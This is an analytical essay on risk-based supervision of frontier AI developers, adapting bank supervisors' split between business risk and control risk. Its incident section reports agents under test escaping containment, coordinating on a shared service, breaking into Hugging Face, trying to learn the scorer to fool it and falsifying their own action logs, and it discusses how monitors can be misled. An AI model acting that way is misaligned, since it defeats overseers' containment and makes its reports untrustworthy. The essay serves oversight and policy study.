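# Risk-based supervision of frontier AI developers: separating business risks from control risks

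## What risk-based supervision is

Supervision is a form of government oversight in which officials may demand non-public information from a firm and have discretion over how to act on what they learn. It developed in banking, and governments use versions of it in aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. Supervision is risk-based when officials rate the risk each firm poses to the objectives the law has given them, and use that rating to decide how much attention to give the firm and how to respond. This is now the norm in banking. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets international minimum standards for bank supervisors, promotes a "forward-looking and risk-based approach" in its Core Principles. More recently, several writers have proposed supervision for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability.

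### Information and discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, explains that a bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. The supervisor may then offer informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a product launch or move to formal enforcement. Wills adds that firms have a reason to be forthcoming, since candour can lead to lighter supervision. The power to gather information and the discretion to act on it also depend on each other. The forum essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that an official who may ask for more than the standard report must use discretion to decide what to ask for.

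Other kinds of regulation lack one power or the other. Under fixed rules, a legislature or agency sets in advance what firms must do, and inspectors check whether they did it. Licensing determines whether a firm may start an activity, whereas a supervisor keeps watching after the firm has its licence. A one-off audit covers a single moment, and the firm can change a lot afterwards. Liability leaves the matter to a court, usually after someone has been harmed.

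Supervisors work alongside all of these, and the threat of withdrawing a licence is a large part of their leverage. They do not replace rules either. In *Clinical supervision*, a lecture he gave as head of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, Sam Woods (2026) rejects the idea that sufficiently powerful supervisors could do without a rulebook. Without one, banks could reasonably complain that they did not know what the state expected of them, different supervisors would treat similar firms differently, and Parliament would have little basis for holding supervisors to account. He prefers to compare a supervisor to a doctor, who forms a hypothesis from tests and conversation, revises it as new information comes in, and should not tell the patient what car to buy.

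The same closeness creates the arrangement's best-known weakness, the risk of capture, in which officials come to favour the firm over the public. Woods thinks this risk is unusually high because supervisors deal every week with capable, well-paid executives whose interest in the firm's health they partly share. Wills lists further problems: officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, firms may not know how to comply, and an agency that holds many companies' secrets becomes a target for hackers.

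### Why supervisors began to sort firms by risk

British bank supervision was informal until a string of failures in the 1970s, and Parliament made it a formal duty of the Bank of England in 1979. After the merchant bank Barings collapsed in the 1990s, critics asked the Bank what it had been doing. One official later conceded that the Bank could not have said how risky it thought Barings was. The legal scholar Julia Black (2004) recorded that admission in *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services*, for which she interviewed senior regulators in the UK, Canada and Australia. She found much the same motives in all three countries. Regulators wanted to catch trouble earlier and to be able to defend their choice to look at one firm and not another.

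The UK Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took over bank supervision from the Bank of England, had a severe case of the second problem. It combined nine earlier regulators, and by 2004 it had 2,165 staff for over 10,000 firms, or nearly five firms per employee. The visiting schedules it inherited had little to do with how much danger a firm posed. A small building society could expect a visit every six months, and a large insurance company one every three years.

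The FSA first sorted firms by impact, meaning how much harm to its objectives would follow if something went wrong at the firm, regardless of how likely that was. It measured impact mostly by size, using total assets and deposits for banks and annual turnover for firms selling financial products. Over 80% of firms fell into the lowest band and about 1% into the highest. The FSA did not assess firms in the lowest band individually. It sampled their regular returns and gave them a call centre number. Firms in the top band had their own contacts at the FSA and what it called a "close and continuous" relationship.

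For every firm above the lowest band, supervisors then judged the probability that the firm would cause the harm. According to the FSA's handbook, this depended on the risks inherent in the business, the firm's operating environment, and the internal systems and controls meant to contain those risks. Impact and probability together set the firm's priority.

The FSA fairly soon found a drawback to sorting firms by impact. At first it all but gave up enforcement against low-impact firms. It resumed some cases as a deterrent after officials realised that those firms would come to think of themselves as unregulated. Black observes that misconduct at one small firm may not matter to the system, but the same misconduct at hundreds of small firms certainly does.

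Scarce staff cannot be the whole explanation, however. The Canadian supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, had around 450 people for some 400 institutions and 1,200 pension plans, and it assessed the risk of every institution. It also refused to rate impact, because it held that customers of a small firm deserve as much protection as customers of a large one. But it judged each firm the way the FSA did, by assessing the danger of the business separately from the quality of its management.

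### Risk to the supervisor's objectives

Supervisors use "risk" more narrowly than businesses do, to mean a risk to supervisory objectives, the public purposes that a statute sets for the agency. The four objectives in the FSA handbook are confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, and less scope for financial crime; shareholders' returns are not included.

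These purposes were too vague to score, so FSA officials asked how the agency might fail instead of how it might succeed. Black reports that they identified fifteen "risks to objectives" in seven groups, including financial failure, misconduct, market abuse and money laundering. The same firm could pose very different levels of each risk. An insurance company with ample assets, for example, might pose a low risk of financial failure but a high risk of misconduct if its salespeople treated customers badly, which may even raise its share price for a time.

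Insolvency is on the list only because depositors and policyholders suffer when a firm fails. By the same logic, if a statute required a supervisor to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI systems, a developer's losses would affect its rating only to the extent that they led it to cut back on safeguards. Even a highly profitable developer could then receive the worst rating in the industry.

### Meta-regulation

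No agency can watch everything a large bank does, so supervisors examine how the bank monitors itself. Black uses the academic term "meta-regulation" for this, meaning the regulation of a firm's own internal regulation. The 1999 Canadian framework described itself as "reliance-based". Its supervisors used the work of the firm's board, senior managers, internal auditors, and risk and compliance staff, along with the opinions of external auditors and actuaries, and assessed how far they could rely on each.

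A supervisor of an AI developer would similarly begin by auditing how the company identifies and manages risk, then examine the underlying evidence where something looked wrong or was unusually important. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives the example of trying to replicate a safety evaluation that had produced a surprising result. The company would remain responsible for the risk itself, as firms do in finance, where the FSA handbook made management responsible for having adequate risk management systems.

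This way of saving effort assumes that the firm's goals match the supervisor's, but they overlap only in part. A firm designs its controls to serve its own goals, mainly profit and market share. Black thinks the overlap is greatest when the supervisor is responsible only for financial soundness, because the firm also wants to survive, and expects it to shrink as the supervisor's mandate widens. An AI company, for example, has less commercial interest in preventing third parties from misusing its model than in staying solvent, so there is less reason to expect that controls that satisfy the company will also satisfy the public. Controls can be poor even where the firm's and supervisor's interests coincide. Black cites Barings, Enron and the Australian insurer HIH, which were all large and apparently sophisticated.

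### Frontier AI developers and the harms people fear from them

There are few such companies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's case, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number in the United States at three to six, while Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, put it at five to ten. With so few firms, the sorting by impact that transformed the FSA would be of little use, since nearly all of them would land in the top band. The method's assessment of each individual firm might still be worth borrowing.

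*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It identified three difficulties for a regulator: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model it has released, and capabilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are more specific about the harms: large-scale cyber attacks, biological weapons development, systems that deceive their users or developers (possibly during training), and systems that commit crimes such as blackmail while acting with little human direction. They also stress how much experts disagree about the size and timing of these risks, and regard reducing that disagreement as perhaps the main task of regulation for now.

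### Why regulate the company

Regulators could target the AI model, its uses, or the company that builds it. Bank supervisors target the company, which Woods says is natural because a deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, so the product's safety is inseparable from the firm's health. He adds that financial crises cost around 43% of GDP on average, which helps explain why capitalist states tolerate such intrusive supervision.

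His argument does not apply directly to AI, because a model is not a claim on its developer. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, whatever happens to the company. Regulating AI companies as entities therefore needs a different justification, which Ball and Ramakrishnan try to provide.

Laws that regulate individual AI models have weaknesses. They usually apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computing time spent on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below California's threshold, yet it beat many frontier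 models at coding and mathematics. Training compute had become a weaker guide to what a model could do. A legislature could instead name dangerous capabilities directly, but then a developer could avoid coverage by not testing for them.

Some dangers also come from the company itself or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent both. Two models that each pose a tolerable risk alone may be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can provide information about pathogens.

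They argue that rules about use work no better, because a user cannot detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a system acquired in training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Under a 2025 Texas bill, they argue, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

They propose instead that a fact about the company should trigger the law, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on the research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare a drug with a bank. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does next, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank, because its developer keeps updating it, monitoring it and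 defending it against attack. This seems right for systems that a developer runs on its own servers, but less so for published weights.

The contrast with model-based regulation is also not absolute. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) defend a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use such a threshold to select companies and then regulate everything those companies do. Regulating the company does not commit a government to supervising it. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the law should demand, and the options they consider range from disclosure duties to inspection as close as that of nuclear plants.

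The main objection to this approach is that it covers too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a small company or a group of volunteers could do serious damage while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need supervision. They admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from everyone else, beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their reply justifies supervising the leading developers, but it also means that the public would not necessarily be safe from AI even if every one of them had a good rating. Evasion is a smaller worry. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and with so few firms the split would be easy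 to notice.

Suppose a supervisor is responsible for supervising such a company and has to rate it. How do financial supervisors assess the danger of a firm's business separately from the quality of its controls, and how do they combine the two judgements? What would each judgement have to cover at an AI developer, across its technical risks, governance, internal audit and dependence on other firms? Given what bank supervisors have missed as well as caught, would the method work for AI developers, and under what conditions?

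## Business risk and control risk told apart

The British, Canadian and Australian supervisors all divided the risk of a firm into the same two parts. Black describes one as inherent risk, which arises in the business itself, and the other as the risk that arises in the firm's own management and control of that inherent risk. The FSA called them business risks and control risks. The Canadian supervisor, known as OSFI, wrote the relation as a formula:

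*Inherent risks, mitigated by quality of risk management = net risk*

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) likewise defined net risk as whatever inherent risk the firm's management and controls leave uncontained.

Business risk is the danger a firm would pose if it had no internal checks. Control risk is the risk that the firm's checks fail to contain that danger, so a high score means weak controls. A one-branch lender with no auditor may have high control risk but threaten few people, while a huge investment bank with excellent controls may still be one of the more dangerous firms in the country.

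OSFI's supervisors used the inherent risk rating to decide which controls to expect. They would want closer oversight at a bank that lends mostly to people with poor credit records than at one with safe borrowers, so the same small audit department could pass at the safer bank and fail at the riskier one. They rated controls by whether they were enough for that particular business.

They also made the two judgements separately for each "significant activity", which could be a line of business, a region or a company-wide process. A major bank might have 70 to 100 business lines, so OSFI grouped them. Its informal rule was that anything bringing in 10% of turnover usually counted as significant. The FSA used a similar rule of thumb of 10% of revenue, pre-tax profit or capital.

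### The FSA's headings

The FSA began to roll out its framework, called ARROW, in 2003. It sorted risks under these headings:

| Business risks | Control risks |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Treatment of customers |
| Market, credit, insurance underwriting and operational risk | Organisation |
| Financial soundness | Internal systems and controls |
| Nature of customers and of products or services | Board, management and staff |
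| | Business and compliance culture |

Market risk is the risk of loss from changing prices, credit risk is the risk that borrowers will not repay, and underwriting risk is the risk that an insurer has charged too little to cover future claims. The FSA divided the headings into several dozen elements and gave its supervisors detailed criteria for each. It later replaced this version with the revised ARROW II, as Manzoor explained in *Hitting the target*.

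Who a firm's customers are and what it sells them is a business risk, since selling complicated bonds to pensioners is riskier than offering savings accounts. How the firm treats those customers is a control risk. Financial soundness is also a business risk, because a firm with little capital is more likely to fail, however well its managers run it. Canada and Australia counted capital in neither category and weighed it against net risk afterwards.

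Operational risk is harder to classify. Bank regulators define it as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events, so a bad process can count as both a business risk and a weak control. A supervisor can tolerate some overlap at a bank whose main business is lending. But an AI developer has few loans or trading positions, and most of the harms that people fear from it would fall under operational risk, where business risk and control risk are hardest to separate.

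### Terms that look alike

Business risk means danger to the supervisor's statutory objectives, not commercial risk to shareholders. The two meanings were close in Canada, however, because OSFI's job was to keep institutions solvent and it measured inherent risk by the possible effect on their capital or earnings.

Company auditors also talk about inherent and control risk, but they mean something else and add a third term. Inherent risk in their model is the chance that a figure in the accounts is materially wrong before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will not catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it too. Auditors often write the chance of approving accounts that are wrong as a product:

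*Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and will accept a 4% chance of approving wrong accounts. Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. The auditor plans enough testing to get it down to that level.

The auditor estimates the chance of an error in a document, whereas a supervisor is concerned with harm to the public. The supervisors' formulas also have no term for what supervisors might miss. The FSA handbook has something close, since officials had to consider how confident they were in the information behind an assessment. That would matter a good deal at an AI developer, where a supervisor may know little about what a new model can do.

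Canada has since given "business risk" a third meaning: the risk to a firm's viability from its business model. OSFI described the framework that uses this definition in its briefing *Supervisory Framework Renewal* (2023) and brought it into effect in April 2024. Business risk is one of the framework's four categories, alongside financial resilience, operational resilience and risk governance. Risk governance, which covers the ability to identify significant risks and manage their impact, is the closest to control risk. Operational resilience, the ability to keep going through a disruption, combines the hazard with the preparation for it. A good Canadian score for business risk would show that a developer had a viable business model but would provide very little information about how dangerous its models were.

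The FSA also used "business risk" inconsistently. Its handbook limited the term to credit, market and operational risk, and listed strategy and customers separately. In ARROW, the term is broader and covers everything hazardous about the firm before its controls are taken into account.

### The two columns at an AI developer

The table below adapts ARROW's headings to a company that trains AI models. It is an extrapolation from bank supervision and not any agency's official scheme. Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

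| Business risk: what the developer does | Control risk: how well it contains the danger |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** what its models can do, such as finding flaws in software or giving advice about pathogens | **Testing:** whether it would discover a dangerous ability or tendency in time |
| **Autonomy:** how long models act without a person, and with which tools | **Security:** whether outsiders or staff could steal model weights or tamper with systems |
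| **Scale of release:** how many people can use a model, and whether the weights are public | **Containment:** whether a model can get out of the environment where it is supposed to run |
| **Internal use:** how much of the company's own research, coding and testing its models do | **Monitoring:** whether someone would notice trouble, and whether anyone would act |
| **Racing strategy:** how far its plans depend on beating competitors to a new capability | **Release decisions:** who can delay or refuse a launch, and on what evidence |
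| **Funding pressure:** how soon it has to find more money | **Culture:** whether staff can raise a concern and have it taken seriously |

Most items in the left-hand column have counterparts in ARROW. Capabilities and autonomy describe the product, and the scale of release describes its customers. Racing is a strategy. Funding pressure is a form of weak financial soundness, and a company short of money may cut safety work or launch early.

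Internal use of AI models has no close equivalent in a bank. An AI model can do damage before it has any customers, whereas a savings account harms nobody until a customer opens one. The bank supervisors' 10% rules would be a poor guide to the significance of internal use, because testing an unreleased model brings in no revenue. A supervisor would instead have to judge an activity's significance by what could go wrong in it.

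Some items seem to fit either category. The size of a launch is a business risk, while the procedure for approving it is a control. Similarly, a plan to be first is a business risk, but how the developer treats an engineer who says the plan is moving too fast is a control risk.

### Refusals, alignment and AI monitors

One way to classify a disputed item is to imagine switching it off. If the hazard remains and only the protection is lost, the item is a control.

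The distinction works well for a refusal classifier, a separate program that reads requests to a model, or its answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier is a control because the developer can turn it off without changing what the model is capable of. But it is a control only where it is running. A classifier on the developer's servers doesn't cover a copy of the model on someone else's computer, or laboratory work for which researchers have disabled it. A supervisor would therefore need to know which activities the classifier covers.

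Alignment, meaning how far a model pursues the goals its developer intends and stays within the limits its developer sets, is harder to classify. It looks more like a property of the product than a control, because the tendencies that training leaves in a model go wherever its weights go, and nobody can switch them off temporarily. There is still a case for calling it a control, since developers pay for alignment training to prevent harm.

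A supervisor can treat the tendencies of a finished model as a business risk, and the methods the developer uses to shape, test and correct them as controls. Bank supervisors make a similar distinction. The quality of a bank's existing loans depends on how well it controlled its lending in the past, but supervisors rate that quality as credit risk, which is a business risk. They still rate the lending procedure as a control because it affects future loans. Refusals trained into a model are among its tendencies, so they belong under business risk. The supervisor should not also record the model's good behaviour as a control, because that would count it twice.

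The comparison fails in one respect. An analyst can look up how many borrowers are behind on their payments, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of alignment, and most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests are weak, the supervisor can't judge the business risk well and also has reason to mark down the controls. The cautious course is then to assume that the model's tendencies are bad. Similarly, under ARROW, a "don't know" on any element produced a medium-to-high rating by default.

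Developers also use AI models to monitor other AI models. This monitoring is a control, but the monitor is itself a capable system with access to sensitive records and perhaps the power to stop work, so it also adds to the internal use counted under business risk. Its value as a control depends on whether it would fail at the same time as the models it monitors. A monitor from the same model family may share their faults, and one that reads logs those models can alter is easy to mislead.

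### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 helps show the difference between business risk and control risk. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced most of the activity to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

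According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July agent activity overloaded the service and took it down, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

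OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

#### What belongs under business risk

The models were capable enough to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also gave them a lot of autonomy. It let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI also ran the models at a large scale, launching tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. About 1,200 of them used the message board, though they should have had no contact with each other, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

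The models' tendencies also belong in this column. METR found agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. The two accounts differ on the attack's purpose. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A supervisor could conclude that the models were strongly inclined to cheat without settling this disagreement.

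#### What belongs under control risk

Containment failed twice, the second time a day after the tests resumed. Many agents had shared login details for the internal service, which gave them a route to the outside that the network restrictions did not block.

OpenAI had been checking its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated on the models its staff used for coding. It had done little monitoring of research work such as these tests, where monitoring was most needed.

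The response to the early signs was also weak. Axios reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. It also plans to clarify who may pause an activity, so this was evidently unclear before.

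The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Giving persistent agents hard problems is part of the developer's business, but failing to remove impossible ones is a weakness in its testing.

#### What falls across the line

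OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and without its usual classifiers, to find out what the models could do without them. This was a sensible aim, and such a test comes close to measuring business risk without controls. But the tests relied on containment for protection that several safeguards provide together in the public product. The decision to run such a test raises the business risk, while the choice of what replaces the missing safeguards is a control, which in this case was inadequate.

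When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the missing safeguards, namely the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A supervisor who looked only at the public product would have formed a much more favourable view than one who looked at the laboratory. This supports OSFI's original practice of rating each activity separately, though OSFI has since moved to rating the whole institution.

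Cheating during training can also turn a control failure into a business risk. The automated graders sometimes gave full marks to an agent that had copied a hidden answer or broken into an off-limits part of the system, and training then reinforced that behaviour. OpenAI found that the rate of such intrusions rose during one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The faulty grading was a control failure when it happened, but by July it had left the model with a tendency to cheat, which is a business risk.

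AI reviewers could have helped. OpenAI offers customers a second model that checks risky actions before the first one carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made both estimates after it knew what to look for. Neither safeguard was in place for these tests, so a rating of this activity would give no credit for them.

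Some evidence casts doubt on how well such monitors would work. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions and had falsified parts of it, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may concern different records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A supervisor could request both sets of records and check. Using human investigators does not entirely avoid the problem, because METR's had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

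The outside evidence also covers much of the business column but little of the control column. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly to understand how the agents had behaved. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, so the control column rests largely on what OpenAI has chosen to report about itself. OpenAI was fairly candid, but a bank supervisor would not normally have to depend on a firm's candour.

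### Whether the columns can stay apart

The best reason to keep two ratings is that a good control record can hide a growing danger. A developer's containment might go two years without failing while its models become much better at finding software flaws. A single rating based on past failures would stay good until the first serious one. A separate business risk rating would rise as soon as the models improved and, under OSFI's method, would raise the standard the controls had to meet. OpenAI says the controls in its research environment reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A supervisor with a separate business risk rating would have had reason to ask, even before any alert, whether that understanding was still current.

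This works only if the supervisor rates business risk in absolute terms. OSFI mostly compared firms with one another, so a "high" rating for commercial lending meant that a bank was in a risky part of the lending market, not that lending itself was risky. Under this method, if five AI developers all improved their models at the same rate, each could keep a moderate rating for years. APRA also began with industry comparisons but aimed to move towards absolute ratings.

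Separate ratings for business risk and control risk also help a supervisor choose a remedy. A developer with weak monitoring should repair it. A developer whose models are too capable for any containment it can build needs to run fewer of them or give them less freedom, rather than improve its paperwork. A firm may also openly choose a high business risk. APRA accepted that some institutions would always be under closer oversight because they had chosen to take more risk in the hope of higher returns.

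The main objection to separating business risk from control risk is that the two are not independent at an AI developer, because a more capable model is both a greater hazard and harder to contain. Most of a bank's business risks cannot weaken its controls. A bad loan, for example, does not interfere with the bank's risk department. The closest equivalent in finance is a rogue trader, who may hide losses from that department.

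A new model can raise both business risk and control risk, so a supervisor who updates only the business rating may underestimate the danger. Suppose that agents make 100 attempts a year to leave their environment and that 1% succeed, which gives one escape. If a new model makes 200 attempts and the controls work as well as before, the supervisor should expect two escapes. But if the new model is also twice as good at getting past the controls, 2% of the 200 attempts will succeed, which gives four escapes. A supervisor who updated only the business rating would expect half that number.

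The incident provides some evidence for this. METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, and much of their joint effort went into tampering with the test and its records. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls. Controls can also affect business risks, as the faulty grading showed. ARROW allowed for this to some extent, because the FSA recognised that a firm's management and controls could increase its business risks as well as reduce them.

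This is a serious objection to combining the two ratings by a fixed formula, but a supervisor can still usefully ask both questions. Capability and containment are different even when one affects the other, and the faults OpenAI reported in its monitoring and response would have been faults with a weaker model too. However, the supervisor cannot carry a control rating over from one model to the next, because a good containment rating applies only to the capabilities the controls were tested against. Whenever the business rating goes up, the control rating should lapse until the controls are retested.

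## How supervisors turn judgements into a score

Once supervisors have rated a firm's business risk and control risk, they usually combine the two ratings to compare firms and decide how strictly to supervise each one. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the ratings.

Two hypothetical AI developers could differ in both business risk and controls. Developer A has high business risk because its models are the most capable in the industry and work alone for days, but it has strong controls, with excellent containment, monitoring and release procedures. Developer B has moderate business risk because its models are less capable, but its controls are weak. Financial supervisors have used several rules for combining such ratings, and which developer is the greater worry depends on the rule.

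### Canada's net-risk table

Under the framework that OSFI published in 1999, supervisors began by identifying a firm's significant activities. For each activity they judged seven kinds of inherent risk: credit, market, insurance, operational, liquidity, legal and regulatory, and strategic. They then judged how well the firm managed those risks, looking at the managers who ran the activity, financial analysis, compliance, internal audit, risk management, senior management and the board. A table, which Black reproduces, gave them the net risk:

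| Quality of risk management | Low inherent risk | Moderate inherent risk | High inherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Acceptable** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Weak** | Moderate | High | High |

Developer A falls in the top right-hand cell and has moderate net risk. Developer B falls in the middle of the bottom row and has high net risk, so OSFI's supervisors would have worried more about B.

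"Moderate" appears three times in the table, along a diagonal, so a fairly harmless activity with weak controls gets the same result as a dangerous one with strong controls. The inherent-risk scale also stops at "high", so strong controls bring any high-risk activity down to moderate, even if the hazard is far worse than anything OSFI had in mind when it drew up the scale. OSFI later added a fourth level to each scale ("above average" for inherent risk and "needs improvement" for controls), which made the steps finer but did not remove this limit.

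Supervisors next used their judgement to combine the net risks of all the activities, giving more weight to the larger ones. OSFI thought turning the ratings into numbers would make the method too complex, so that "the forest gets lost for the trees". Supervisors then weighed the overall net risk against the firm's capital and earnings to reach a composite rating of low, moderate, above average or high, and noted whether it was getting better or worse. By March 2003 OSFI had assessed 204 institutions and rated over 75% of them low or moderate and only 1.5% high.

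The capital step would do much less for an AI developer. A bank's capital absorbs its losses, so depositors may lose nothing even when the bank's loans go bad. A developer's cash might pay compensation after a disaster, but it cannot undo deaths. The developer's score would therefore depend almost entirely on the net-risk table.

The composite rating led to one of five stages of intervention. At Stage 0 OSFI carried on with routine supervision. At Stage 1 it told the firm its concerns, watched it more closely and might ask its auditor to investigate. At Stage 2 the firm's solvency was at risk, and OSFI put the firm on a watchlist, notified the minister and could restrict its business. At Stage 3 the firm's solvency was in serious doubt, and OSFI could send in outside inspectors or push the firm to find a buyer. At Stage 4 OSFI could take control of the firm's assets. Firms with a low rating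 went to Stage 0, those with a moderate rating to Stage 0 or 1 depending on which way their risk was moving, and those with a high rating to Stage 2 or beyond.

OSFI took the idea of set responses from an American law that requires specific action when a bank's capital falls to certain levels. But it rejected automatic numerical triggers because financial figures tend to worsen only after trouble has begun, so it included softer signs, such as whether a firm followed its own risk policies. A count of past safety incidents at an AI developer would also tend to worsen only after trouble had begun.

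### ARROW's highest score

The British FSA started with impact. Its officials set the boundaries between impact bands partly by checking whether the results matched their own sense of which firms mattered. Black also found some political adjustments. For example, the FSA gave a pound deposited in a credit union a higher impact rating than a pound deposited in a bank. It already knew it would have to spend a lot of staff time bringing credit unions into regulation, and the higher rating justified that time.

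For firms above the lowest band, supervisors then assessed probability. They divided ARROW's headings into 45 elements and scored each element against the seven groups of risks to the FSA's objectives, such as financial failure and money laundering, which could require 315 judgements about one firm. The FSA's software then gave each group the highest score among its elements, on a scale of low, medium-low, medium-high and high. Unlike OSFI and APRA, the FSA did not weight the elements by their importance to the firm.

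Taking the highest score ensures that one alarming answer sets the result, even alongside forty reassuring ones. Where a group includes both business and control elements, good controls therefore cannot offset a dangerous business. A and B would both score high, A because of its models and B because of its weak controls.

The drawback is that false alarms become more likely as the list gets longer. Suppose a firm is sound on all 45 elements, but supervisors have a 5% chance of wrongly giving each one a high score. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one high score is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

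Supervisors could override the software if they gave reasons, but they could also re-enter the individual scores, which left no record. Panels of senior managers reviewed the results, but Black notes a danger that supervisors would first decide what they thought of a firm and then fill in the scores to match.

ARROW's medium-high default for a "don't know" would also need changing for AI developers. The default is cautious if the true risk is probably lower, but a developer whose model deserved a high risk score would get a lower one by leaving the supervisor ignorant. Where the possible harm is extreme, a supervisor should treat "don't know" as the worst score until the developer provides evidence.

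### Australia's fourth power

APRA, the Australian supervisor, used arithmetic to turn its judgements into a score. In October 2002, after the collapse of the insurer HIH, it introduced the Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS) to rate firms and the Supervisory Oversight and Response System (SOARS) to decide what to do about them.

APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) sets out the later version of the method. Supervisors gave scores from 0, the best, to 4, the worst, to the nearest tenth. For each of six types of risk (strategy and planning, liquidity, operational, credit, market and investment, and insurance) they scored the inherent risk and the controls separately and took a simple average:

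*Net risk = (inherent risk + management and control) ÷ 2*

Supervisors gave the board, the management team and risk governance a single score each. They weighted all nine categories by importance to the firm, with the weights adding up to 100%. They scored capital separately, usually giving a weight of 50% to the firm's existing capital, 25% to its earnings and 25% to its ability to raise more capital. They then combined net risk and capital into an "overall risk of failure", again scored from 0 to 4.

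In the original version, which Black describes, supervisors added up the inherent risks and the controls separately, then combined the two totals. Excellent lending controls could therefore partly make up for poor computer security. From 2008, APRA compared each type of risk with the controls meant for it, so supervisors could see any mismatch, although the weighted total could still dilute its effect.

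APRA then converted the overall score into an index of how likely the firm was to fail:

*Probability index = (overall risk of failure)⁴*

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give indexes of 1, 16, 81 and 256. APRA chose this curve because it roughly matches how default rates rise as credit ratings worsen. Black's interviewees gave another reason, which she regards as the main one. People tended to underestimate risks, and a steep curve would force supervisors to respond more firmly than they might have liked.

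The curve has the most effect when supervisors apply it before averaging. Suppose a firm has ten equally important elements, nine scored 1 and one scored 4. The ordinary average is 1.3, and 1.3⁴ is about 3, which is comparable to an A credit rating in APRA's guide. If supervisors instead raise each score to the fourth power and then average, they get (9 × 1 + 256) ÷ 10 = 26.5, which is comparable to BB+ and puts the firm in the "high" category. Black reports that APRA used the second method. One official told her that a supervisor who saw 16 low scores out of 18 would wrongly say the firm was fine.

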